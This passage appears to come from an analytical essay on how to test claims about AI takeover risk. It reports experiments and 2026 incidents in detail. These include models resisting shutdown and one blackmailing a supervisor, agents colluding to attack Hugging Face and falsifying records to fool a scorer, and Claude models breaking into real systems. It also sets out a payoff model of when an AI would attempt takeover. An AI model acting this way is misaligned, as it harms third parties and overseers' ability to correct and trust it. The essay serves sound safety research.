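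- Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".
- ChatGPT began to flatter users excessively after an update.
- Chatbots drove some users to delusion, psychosis or suicide.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that this is just what we would expect from "alien drives", and not if it were easy to make AI nice. Barnett and colleagues reply that humans do everything on the list. People blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They conclude that the list supports a theory of human drives instead.

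Each side is comparing a different pair of theories. The list is evidence against the theory that niceness is easy to train, although it would be stronger evidence if we knew how many ordinary and unusual cases went well. But it hardly helps us choose between alien and human drives, because both theories allow for blackmail and flattery. Barnett and colleagues are therefore right that the list doesn't show alien drives, but they go too far when they say it shows the opposite of what Yudkowsky and Soares claim.

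*The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, gives a more detailed version of the human theory. A language model first learns to predict text, and doing this well requires learning to imitate the people and characters in it. Developers then train it to play one character, the helpful assistant. On this theory, each piece of training changes the model's picture of the assistant's character. A person who secretly puts security holes in other people's code is probably malicious, so training a model to do so makes it malicious in other ways. If the user asks for insecure code, perhaps as an exercise, writing it implies nothing bad about the character. Researchers have found that training a model on much the same code, but with such a request included, does not make it broadly malicious.

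Marks and colleagues say it would count against their theory if an AI behaved very differently from any real person, fictional character or other figure in its training text. They expect dangerous AI to show familiar traits, such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. Carlsmith reads the evidence so far in a similar way. He finds that when models deceive people or resist shutdown, they mostly do so for reasons we can understand, such as finishing a task. He knows of no especially worrying case in which a model went rogue to pursue a strange goal, but he still finds it plausible that the models' underlying motives are alien.

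It can be hard to tell what counts as strange. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4 an opening sentence about hiding its secret goal, it wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. Few people want that, but an AI obsessed with paperclips is a cliché in writing about AI risk, so the model was probably imitating a familiar character. S.K. suggests GPT-4o's fascination with spirals and the mystical "spiritual bliss" of some Claude models as better candidates for alien drives. But the training text also contains plenty of human mystics whom the models could be imitating.

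The human theory can also explain away odd behaviour. Models have said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and some will obey a harmful request if it comes with a particular string of gibberish. No human character does this, but Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is trying to play a human-like character and failing, as a drunk author might write a character badly. This may well be true, but if every strange behaviour counts as a mistake, nothing could count against the theory.

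We can distinguish mistakes from drives by what a model does when its behaviour is blocked. A model that has made a mistake should not go to any trouble to repeat it, and more capable models should make the mistake less often. A model with a drive should look for another route, give up other things to reach its goal, and do this more skilfully as it becomes more capable. If researchers found models doing all this in pursuit of something that no person or character would want, that would be strong evidence for alien drives. If they searched several generations of models for such behaviour and found only vanity, fear, ambition and the like, that would be evidence for human drives.

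Human drives might not be much safer. S.K. remarks that aligning an AI that has them may be no easier than keeping Germans from supporting the Nazis would have been. A reader who replied to Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum called alien preferences a red herring, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims would also endanger everyone else. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that a human-like character would not develop into a superintelligence the way a person would, and so would end up with different values. But Carlsmith thinks even alien motives might be safe enough if they reliably led a model to refuse to go rogue. Finding out whether the drives are alien would therefore test a premise of the book, but not the whole claim about risk.

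### What defenders reply

Yudkowsky answers the charge by arguing that it can be easier to predict where something will end up than how it will get there. Anyone can predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner, even though nobody can predict every move it will make. Likewise, we can't say when a single atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but we can be almost certain that it will have decayed within the hour.

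Knowledge that lets us predict how something ends often also tells us something about what happens before then. If we have a million atoms with a half-life of one minute, about half of them will decay in the first minute. A beginner playing a strong chess program will probably lose some pieces before losing the game, and we are confident of the result because such programs have beaten people many times. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the earth can say where to point a telescope next week. It would be unfair to ask Yudkowsky and Soares to predict which company will build superintelligence or in what year. But if they know enough about training to be nearly certain how it ends, they should also know something unusual about the models that training produces along the way.

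Another defence, also raised in the discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, is that the argument is logical rather than empirical. Someone who can work out how a capable AI could deceive its trainers has reason to worry, even if no existing model can do it. This is a good reason to take the possibility seriously. But a logical argument is only as certain as its premises, and the book's main premise, about what kind of drives training creates, is a factual claim that researchers can investigate in the models people already train.

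Defenders also say that the optimists' theory is just as untested. Barnett and colleagues expect people to notice and correct problems in moderately powerful AI, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5, but nobody has tried this on a system that could resist correction. S.K. mentions *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast in which developers improve one system after another and notice a problem only once a system is already working against them. The story shows how developers could miss a problem for a long time, but not how likely that is. Barnett and colleagues can reply that noticing and correcting problems made cars and planes safer. The two sides disagree partly about whether AI is similar enough to cars and planes, so neither can treat its own view as the default and leave the other to find all the evidence.

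One reply is that if a theory of catastrophe and a theory of safety make the same predictions until it is nearly too late, anyone who calls the first unfalsifiable has to say the same about the second. Critics object that in Popper's sense of the word, a claim can be unfalsifiable while its opposite is falsifiable. For example, finding a white raven would falsify the claim that none exist, but no observation could falsify the claim that one exists somewhere.

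Both sides are right, because they mean different things. When we ask which of two theories, A and B, an observation favours, the comparison is symmetric. The likelihood ratio of A to B is one divided by the ratio of B to A, so an observation that tests one theory against the other tests both equally. Without such an observation, neither theory gains support over the other.

The symmetry does not apply to how people behave, though. If one side works hard to find predictions that could count against it while the other keeps its claims vague, as fortune-tellers do, we can fairly trust the vague side less, even if both theories have been tested the same number of times.

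The choice of rival also matters. In 2010, someone who expected AI to become powerful and then dangerous disagreed with most people about whether it would become powerful. She was right about that, which counts against their view but not against the view that AI would become powerful and be safe.

### How to find a discriminating prediction

The following procedure should help two sides that are willing to cooperate:

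1. Choose two theories, and state what each implies about AI systems that exist now or will exist soon.
2. List possible observations, and ask each side how probable each one is on its own theory.
3. Cross out every observation to which both sides give about the same probability.
4. For those that remain, look for a third explanation, and change the test to rule it out.
5. Before anyone runs the test, get both sides to write down how far each result would move them.

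Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's good behaviour is brittle, while Barnett and colleagues think developers mostly get what they train for. Each side's objections to the other's evidence suggest where to look for a test that separates the two theories. Yudkowsky and Soares say ordinary conversations are weak evidence, because developers trained the model on them. Barnett and colleagues say the same of tricks designed to make a model misbehave, because they see no reason to think a superintelligence will spend its time among people trying to trick it. Neither objection rules out evidence from situations that are unfamiliar to the model but in which nobody is trying to trick it.

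Suppose a developer trains a model not to fake results in programming, until it does so in only 1% of programming tasks. Independent researchers then give it 50 tasks of a kind that it never met in training, such as keeping a laboratory's records or a charity's accounts, where it could also fake a result. Say that the brittle theory predicts faking in 10% of these tasks and the other theory predicts 2%. (These rates are invented, and each side would have to supply its own.)

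| Observation | Probability if good behaviour is brittle | Probability if developers get what they train for | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most users find the model helpful | 99% | 99% | 1 |
| Someone finds a trick that makes it break its rules | 99% | 99% | 1 |
| It fakes results in three or more of the 50 unfamiliar tasks | 89% | 8% | 11 |

If the model fakes three or more results, the odds shift towards the brittle theory by a factor of about 11, and if it fakes two or fewer, they shift against it by a factor of about 8. These figures assume that the tasks are independent, so they would not hold for 50 versions of the same spreadsheet.

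The model might also fake a result because it can't do the task, or because it doesn't understand that faking is wrong. The researchers should choose tasks it can complete honestly, and ask it in a separate conversation whether faking would be acceptable. They should also check whether it can tell it is being tested, since it might then behave better than usual.

Both sides may be tempted to explain away a result that counts against them. Yudkowsky and Soares could say that a well-behaved model is still too weak to tell us anything, and Barnett and colleagues could say that developers will soon fix a badly behaved one. A side that would say this whatever happened should admit it at step 5 and propose a different test. But the claim that developers will fix the model can itself be tested. The developer can train the model to stop faking laboratory records, and the researchers can then try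 it on another unfamiliar kind of work. The faking should come back at about the same rate each time if good behaviour is brittle, but start at a lower rate with each new kind of work if developers learn from their corrections.

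## Testing parts of the claim on existing AI systems

Researchers cannot test the whole takeover claim on existing models, but they can test smaller claims within it. An AI that took control would have to resist shutdown, stick to a goal that its developers did not intend, and misbehave in situations unlike its training. Researchers have run experiments on all three behaviors, and several accidents in 2026 also served as tests of some of them.

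### Laboratory models of misalignment

Many of the experiments use what researchers usually call a "model organism" of misalignment, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies of biology. This is an AI system that they deliberately train, or place in a special situation, so that it shows a feared behaviour they can study. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a well-known example, in which researchers gave Claude Opus 4 a set of invented emails. The model could infer from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

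The blackmail experiment shows that a model can blackmail someone, and researchers can change the emails to find out what the behaviour depends on. But they designed the situation to elicit blackmail, so they can't use the result to estimate how often models do it unprovoked. Similarly, biologists who give mice a tumour can learn how it grows and whether a drug shrinks it, but not how many wild mice get cancer. To estimate how often models blackmail people unprovoked, researchers would have to look at ordinary use. If a model did something alarming in one conversation in a million, an investigator would need to read about three million randomly chosen conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

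Knowing that a behaviour is possible is still useful, because one that occurs once in a million conversations would occur about a thousand times in a billion.

### Do models resist shutdown?

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, reported that some models sabotage attempts to turn them off. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran the fullest version of the experiment, which Thorstad summarises. They gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems, which each model had to request one at a time. Partway through, each model received a warning that its next request would shut it down. Schlatter and colleagues counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

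One explanation is that the models want to survive. Another is that they had two conflicting instructions, to finish the maths and to accept the shutdown, and nobody had told them which mattered more. Schlatter and colleagues tried telling the models to comply with a shutdown. GPT-5 then never resisted and o3 resisted 2% of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. Adding that the model should comply even if this interfered with its task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%. The rate fell to 2% only when the instructions gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

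Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a test of the two explanations against each other, in which researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar set-up 1,000 times for each version of the instructions. The middle columns of this table show what we should expect under each explanation.

| What the researchers told the model | If it has a strong drive to survive | If its instructions conflict | Runs in which it complied at once |
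|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | Resists | Often resists | 7% |
| It may get a shutdown message and must comply | Resists | Resists less | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else, and it should keep requesting problems | Resists | Complies | 100% |
| The same, but it will also be wiped and replaced by a newer model | Resists most | Complies | 100% |
| To shut down once it had handed in its answers | Resists | Complies | 100% |

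The 7% figure is less alarming than it looks because Google DeepMind counted anything other than an immediate request for the next problem as a failure to comply, even if the model only tried to save its answers first. Palisade counted only successful sabotage, so we can't compare the two sets of figures directly.

The last two rows are the most informative. If the model were resisting shutdown in order to survive, it should have resisted most when it was about to be replaced, and finishing the maths should have made no difference. Gemini's written reasoning also suggests that survival was not the motive. Whenever it failed to comply after the advance warning, its reasoning cited the need to complete its task or avoid losing its work. The same clear instructions also removed all resistance from o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each.

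A thousand runs without resistance do not prove that the model never resists. If it resisted 0.3% of the time, the chance of seeing no resistance in 1,000 runs would be 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so we can be fairly confident only that the true rate is below 0.3%. The clear instructions also both stated which instruction had priority and told the model what to do next, so we don't know how much each change contributed. The researchers did not test these instructions on Grok 4, which had resisted most.

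Palisade's attempts at clearer instructions worked less well than Google DeepMind's, even when Google DeepMind tested both in its own set-up. Google DeepMind's researchers took this as further evidence that models are very sensitive to wording and don't have a strong drive to survive. They said models might still have a mild preference for survival, but the experiment was too noisy to measure it. They also thought the original finding pointed to a real danger of accidents, since developers can't foresee every conflict between their instructions.

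Palisade's side says it never claimed to have found a survival instinct, and agrees that the models mostly resisted in order to finish the task. But some people think this is what we should worry about. A reader of the Google DeepMind study pointed out that the theory of power-seeking only requires an AI to notice that it can't finish its work if someone turns it off, not to value survival for its own sake. Another participant replied that avoiding shutdown to finish one task is different from a general habit of self-preservation, and that the results don't require such a habit to explain them. The first reader saw no real difference, arguing that a model that thinks further ahead will notice that staying switched on helps with many tasks.

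An experiment could help settle this. When Gemini had finished its maths, it had nothing else to do, so even a model that thought far ahead had no reason to resist shutdown. Researchers could let a model finish one task, tell it that more work is waiting tomorrow, and then ask it to shut down. If it resisted more often than a model with no further work, that would support the first reader.

Thorstad gives four reasons why Palisade's results don't show that future systems will resist shutdown when the alternative is a catastrophe. The models were not doing anything harmful, Palisade studied only one task, the resistance came mostly from one model out of thirteen, and clearer instructions eliminated it. His third reason understates how much other models resisted, because o3 and GPT-5 also did so about nine times in ten until they were told not to. But he is right that the experiments provide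 little evidence about what a model would do if it had to let a disaster happen in order to continue. They support the narrower claim, which he accepts, that some models resist shutdown in some situations.

### Wrong goals or no consistent goal

The argument for catastrophe also assumes that a superintelligence will pursue its goal consistently. The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) doubted this, because humans are the most intelligent animals and yet, he wrote, "a hot mess" of changing and self-defeating aims. He hypothesised that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. If this is true of AI, its failures should look more like industrial accidents than a plan to take over.

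He tested the idea with 14 scientists, most of whom had worked on both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them listed 60 entries in all, made up of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and organisations. Five ranked all the entries by intelligence, and six ranked them by coherence, including how well we can explain each one's behaviour as the pursuit of a single fixed goal. (One person did two of these jobs.) He didn't tell them his hypothesis, he shuffled the lists, and nobody ranked both qualities. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the entries one group considered more intelligent were the ones the other group considered less coherent.

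This was a survey of opinions, and Sohl-Dickstein called it a pilot. The people ranking intelligence mostly agreed, but those ranking coherence often did not, so they may have understood the word differently. We may also see a crow as less coherent than a sea anemone only because we understand fewer of its actions. A less coherent agent can still be more effective. For example, an agent that directs 30% of its 100 units of ability at its goal applies 30 units, while one that directs 80% of its 10 units applies 8.

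To his credit, he named a warning sign, writing that we should worry more about the frightening kind of misalignment if intelligence and coherence began to rise together.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study that Sohl-Dickstein also worked on, measured the behaviour of AI models directly. They divided a model's errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. They defined incoherence as variance divided by total error. Suppose a thermometer reads 3 degrees too high on average, and its readings have a standard deviation of 1 degree. Its total error is 3² + 1² = 10, and its incoherence is 10%. A thermometer that reads 1 degree too high on average, with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, has the same total error, but its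 incoherence is 90%.

The researchers put each question to a model at least 30 times. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about how an AI should behave. Variance accounted for a larger share of the models' error as they reasoned longer or took more actions.

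Difficult questions might explain this, since models take longer on them and are also more likely to guess. So Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but much less consistent in their errors. This is a good control for difficulty, but a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the wrong answers to a question than a short one can, whatever model is answering.

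Larger versions of Qwen3 were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less coherent on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small models were trained to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error.

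*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical essay, argues that the study reports these results selectively, and that in most experiments larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. It also objects to the study's definition of incoherence, under which a superintelligence that almost never made a mistake could still count as highly incoherent, and still be dangerous, if its few mistakes were random. One of the researchers replied that "coherence" had been a confusing word for what they had measured, and that they had overstated some of the implications for superintelligence.

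Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the hasty blog post that accompanied the study but defended the study itself. He argued that greater intelligence does not consistently make a model's errors more coherent, and that longer tasks reliably make them less coherent. He would also prefer a powerful model whose errors are mostly random, because its bad behaviour is less likely to be consistent over time or across copies. He thinks measured trends are a better guide to superintelligence than thought experiments.

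The critic also thinks the study assumes away AI systems that deceive people. Sohl-Dickstein answers that a deceptive system would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about something other than what we want. That is true if the test includes a situation in which the system would act on its real goal. If the system behaved perfectly in every other situation, a test without such a situation would measure no error. The study also used tasks with clear right answers and, its researchers believe, no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what people wanted. They say bias could dominate where there is such a mismatch, which is the situation people who fear misalignment have in mind.

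### A result that researchers did not expect

The model that began to praise Nazis after learning to write insecure code is an example of what researchers call emergent misalignment. Before Jan Betley and colleagues published the finding in 2025, they showed other researchers a list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. Those surveyed rated the real results as highly surprising.

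Neither side can therefore count the finding as a successful prediction. Pessimists can say that it shows how little developers understand about training, and optimists can treat it as good news, but both interpretations came after the result. The theory that a model learns to play a character explains the result well, but it deserves less credit than if Marks and colleagues had published it before the experiment. It will deserve more if it correctly predicts which other kinds of training have the same effect.

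Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied what determines how far the bad behaviour spreads, since it affects some test questions much more than others. They varied the schedule of the narrow training to see whether a model could learn the narrow task equally well and behave better elsewhere, but found no strong example. They could partly predict which questions the model would behave badly on by looking at its internal activity when it read them before the narrow training. They also found that the internal changes caused by the training overlapped a good deal between when the model read training examples and when it read test questions. We would expect this if one shift inside the model were affecting both.

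These are also laboratory models. The researchers chose the harmful examples, so the results don't show how often a developer's ordinary training goes wrong in this way. But they give developers a reason to test a model on unrelated questions after training it for a narrow job.

### The comparison with ape language

In ape-language research of the 1970s, a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky learned many signs and seemed to combine them into sentences. When his teacher Herbert Terrace studied the video recordings, he found that Nim was mostly copying signs his teachers had just made.

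Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they argue that research on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues a goal of its own, could go wrong in the same way as the ape research. They think the ape research attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and description, and lacked a strong theory.

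All three faults are easy to find in discussions of the experiments above. People who saw a survival instinct in the shutdown results were attributing a human trait to the models. The blackmail story is only an anecdote unless we know how often the model tried blackmail and what happened when researchers changed the emails. Few people had said beforehand what each theory of AI motives predicted about either experiment.

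Researchers who run such experiments answer that showing something can happen is useful, although it is not enough to explain a model's behaviour. An anecdote can be enough to show that something is possible. For example, a single ape that clearly made up new sentences would have refuted the claim that no ape can.

Defenders can also say that a model's actions matter more than its state of mind. If a model deletes a company's records, the company has lost them whether or not the model "wanted" to do harm. But we need to know why the model deleted them to predict what it will do next. A model that disobeys because its instructions are unclear should stop once we clarify them, but a model that is determined to survive may keep disobeying.

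Unlike ape researchers, AI researchers can run the same model a thousand times from the same starting point and change one sentence, as Google DeepMind did. This makes the three faults easier to avoid, so there is less excuse for them.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave better if it detects that it is being tested, just as a driver slows down when he sees a police car. Testers may then learn little about how the model usually behaves.

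Suppose a dangerous model would misbehave in 60% of tests and a safe model never would. A clean result has a probability of 40% if the model is dangerous and 100% if it is safe, so it multiplies the odds that the model is dangerous by 0.4. Now suppose the dangerous model recognises 90% of tests and behaves well in all of those. The probability that it gives a clean result rises to

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94,

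so the result hardly changes the odds. Repeating the test won't help much if the model recognises it every time.

A bad result can also be less worrying if the model recognised that it was being tested. Google DeepMind found that Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33% of the runs in which it did not comply at once. The figure was 89% for runs in which it was warned in advance and still didn't comply. Some of the "resistance" may therefore have come from the model interpreting the shutdown as something the researchers wanted it to get round.

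Researchers can make tests more realistic, or give a model different amounts of evidence that a situation is real and see whether its behaviour changes. They can also study what models do outside tests. Accidents provide some of this evidence, but unlike experiments, they are not designed to distinguish between explanations.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software. (An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by itself.) OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, learned in six days at OpenAI.

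About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not built this model to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. So the incident shows, as a model built for that purpose could not, that such an attack can happen when nobody is trying to produce one.

The agents' reasoning suggests that they were just trying to pass the test. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and many agents given such a task looked for another way to pass. They believed that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify cheats, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to learn how the scorer worked. In fact OpenAI was not using such a scorer, and the agents could have passed with answers they already had.

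METR found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group to cheat and because they were inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own task to get information for the others. The agents were also very interested in falsifying the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records contained small falsifications. In the cases METR saw, the agents wrote that they wanted to fool the scorer, not people.

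Of the agents that had been exchanging messages for some hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. This doesn't mean that 90% of all agents would attack a company if they could, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and METR studied only those that had found the others, many of which had impossible tasks.

The evidence about motives is also weaker because three people had far too much material to read and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out. METR also did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

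### Four break-ins by Claude models

An assessment Anthropic published in September 2026 covers four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but an error had left them connected. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as serious. We can't infer a rate of one in 120 million from this, because the models may have had no opportunity to break into anything in most of that work.

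In July, when Anthropic knew of three of the incidents, it thought they were closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that their surroundings were simulated. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* reports that Anthropic also warned that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. Anthropic then ran some controlled comparisons by restarting the models from points in the original records, changing what they had seen, and recording what they did next.

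The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. If the model had simply believed that everything was simulated, stronger signs of reality should have made it more cautious. Anthropic added such signs at the point where the model was about to commit to this plan. The share of runs in which the model said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still carried on in about 45% of runs, much as before.

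Complete indifference to real harm doesn't fit the results either. When Anthropic inserted a line stating that the system was live on the public internet, the model abandoned its original route in every run, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the model's next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three steps earlier. The model seems to have kept going because it was already following that route.

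The model also interpreted the evidence in a way that suited its plan. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence by itself to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence of the real internet only three times, or about 1% of the time.

The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as allowed by the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was not allowed. An internal research model stopped after identifying its target as real, but when Anthropic reran it, it continued on most attempts.

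Anthropic concluded that the models had acted recklessly and that their reasoning was biased. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the task, worked with other agents or tried to escape oversight. Anthropic stands to benefit from this conclusion, and it relied heavily on AI models to classify the results. METR has agreed to investigate independently.

The incidents also show that planned tests can miss serious misalignment. Anthropic admits that its checks before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. It has since built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise, in which that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after saying, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so we don't know whether they would have done the same to a real company.

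### What the motives support

Both sets of incidents support the hypothesis that models sometimes pursue a task recklessly. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also strongly focused on how they would be scored. This fits a suggestion made about the shutdown experiments, that models behave as though a hidden grader were always watching because developers train them by grading their work. A commenter on Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, in which the investigator Ajeya Cotra calls the attack a major warning shot, similarly suggests that hiding information and influencing the evaluator can help a system that is trying very hard to complete its task.

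That can't be the whole explanation, since some agents put their own scores at risk to help others. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they helped, but METR did not investigate this.

Some agents volunteered for experiments that could crash their own runs. This behaviour also counts against a strong drive to survive, though recruiters often chose agents that already had little time left.

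The attack doesn't fit well with a simple version of the hot mess hypothesis. Hundreds of agents worked for days towards the same unwanted end, and their failures were not random. But the agents were sharing plans, so we can't count them as hundreds of independent attempts. Hägele and colleagues had also made an exception for cases in which training rewards the wrong thing, and an excessive interest in scores may be such a case.

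People who expect AI to seek power can point out that the agents gained access to other people's systems just to get a test score. This supports the weaker claim that power is useful for many goals and that models will sometimes take it, but it doesn't show that they value power for its own sake. One of the main organisers among the agents seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face once it found nothing there to help with the task, but its record ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time.

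Neither investigation found evidence of a secret plan against humanity. A model waiting to carry out such a plan would have had little reason to attract so much attention for a score. But the investigators learned about the models' motives mainly from what the models wrote, which doesn't always include everything that influences them.

The incidents don't fully settle the argument between Coxon and Ball either. Careless security clearly played a part, and Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated. But the open connection doesn't explain why a model went on attacking after it saw signs that its target was real. Anthropic could investigate this because it still had the models and could rerun them. OpenAI had deactivated the main model behind the Hugging Face attack and closed it to researchers, so METR could not put it in a sealed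 environment and see whether it would look for a way out.

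## Extending results to more capable systems

In all of these experiments and accidents, people could switch the models off. Critics of AI risk claims say that nobody can test claims about AGI before AGI exists, so findings about today's models don't help. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that what we learn from weak AI systems will hold for strong ones, but they see this as the main reason to be afraid.

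### The argument that we get only one try

Barnett and colleagues quote a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares contrast the time before an AI is able to defeat humanity with the time after. At first, the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist when people change its goals. Later, it would succeed if it tried, so it must never try. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap between these two periods, but the ideas "need to work after the gap, on the first try".

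Engineers sometimes succeed on a first try. NASA first landed on Mars in 1976, with Viking 1. It couldn't test the parachute there beforehand, so in 1972 it tested the design high above New Mexico, where the air is about as thin as on Mars. The engineers knew which differences between the two planets would affect a parachute. Nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI's behaviour changes once it could win a fight with humanity, which makes a single try much more frightening.

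Barnett and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp line between before and after. They note that Microsoft would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world, and they expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, in which they could resist control in some circumstances but not others. During that stage, people could notice problems and correct them. Barnett and colleagues also imagine people using genetic engineering to make each generation smarter. The enhanced people might eventually be able to defeat everyone else, but society would have had many chances to make the engineering safer before then.

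Defenders of the one-try argument answer that even if AI capabilities rise gradually, there will be a first time when AI systems, alone or together, could take over if they tried. Everything people have learned by then will come from systems that could not. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to enslaving young dragons. They argue that it doesn't much matter how slowly the dragons grow, because they will wait until they are grown to attack. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so we can't know whether slow growth would make them safer. The genetically enhanced people in Barnett and colleagues' own comparison don't exist either, so it has the same limitation.

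A simple model shows how a gradual rise in ability could cause a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose an AI would gain *b* from a successful takeover and lose *c* from a failed one, perhaps because people would retrain it. If *p* is its chance of success, it should try only when

*p* × *b* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, or *p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

If a system would lose nine times as much from a failed attempt as it would gain from a successful one, it should wait until its chance of success is above 90%. That chance could rise from 1% to 89% over ten generations of models without any attempts, and the eleventh generation might then make one.

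This assumes that the AI judges its chances accurately. Suppose instead that the real chance of success is one in a million, but one copy in 10,000 wrongly thinks it is above 90%. If a million copies are running, about a hundred will try and almost certainly all of them will fail, giving us plenty of warning. The break-ins of 2026 suggest that models can badly misjudge their situation, which supports Barnett and colleagues on this point. But copies of the same model may all make the same mistake or all avoid it, and developers may train away the rash models and keep the patient ones. Researchers could investigate the first possibility by asking many copies of a model whether a plan would work and measuring how much their answers differ.

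Both sides should care how much more capable the first AI able to defeat us will be than the systems people have tested thoroughly. They will have to extrapolate only a little if the gap is small, but a lot if AI has rapidly improved itself in the meantime. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks nobody can confidently put an upper limit on the risk even a few months ahead, because we don't know whether such self-improvement will suddenly produce much more powerful systems.

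### What each side expects from the next models

Neither side has published a full list of predictions about successive models, but we can work out some of what their theories imply.

| What we could observe | If people can correct problems as they go | If methods fail once an AI can win |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness in ordinary use | Improves | Improves until the AI could win |
| A fix that worked on the last model | Usually works on the next | Often stops working when models gain new abilities |
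| New kinds of misbehaviour | Start out mild, and developers soon correct them | Keep appearing, and corrections cover only familiar cases |
| Attempts to resist control | Clumsy failures come long before any dangerous attempt | A capable model hides its intentions until it can succeed |

The first row doesn't distinguish between the two views. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger, writing as evhub, called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but said he remained very worried about future ones. Optimists can agree with him about current models and still disagree about what to expect from future ones.

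The second and third rows are more useful because people can check them with each new model. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares argues that researchers have to understand an AI better to make it pursue the right goal, and that the same understanding helps other people make it more capable. He expects the big gains in capability to come first, so that alignment research is always catching up. If he is right, developers should not be getting any quicker at making new abilities safe. We could test this by measuring the time between when each ability first appears and when independent testers can no longer find the model seriously misusing it.

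### Testing an extrapolation

Nobody can check a forecast about superintelligence yet, but we can check whether the same method of forecasting works over shorter distances:

1. Fit a trend to models released before a certain date.
2. Use it to predict the next model's result, with a range, before anyone measures it.
3. Compare the prediction with the result, and with what a rival trend predicted.

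The best-known trend in AI is the growth of METR's "time horizon". METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's horizon is the length of task that it completes about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast from January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and at that pace the longest would be somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra suspected that the pace had increased, so she guessed 24 hours, with a 60% chance of between about 15 and 40. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. By March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too low.

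It would be a mistake to conclude that the new model had refuted the old trend. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. If horizons double every seven months, it should have reached

5 × 2^(2.5/7) ≈ 6.4 hours.

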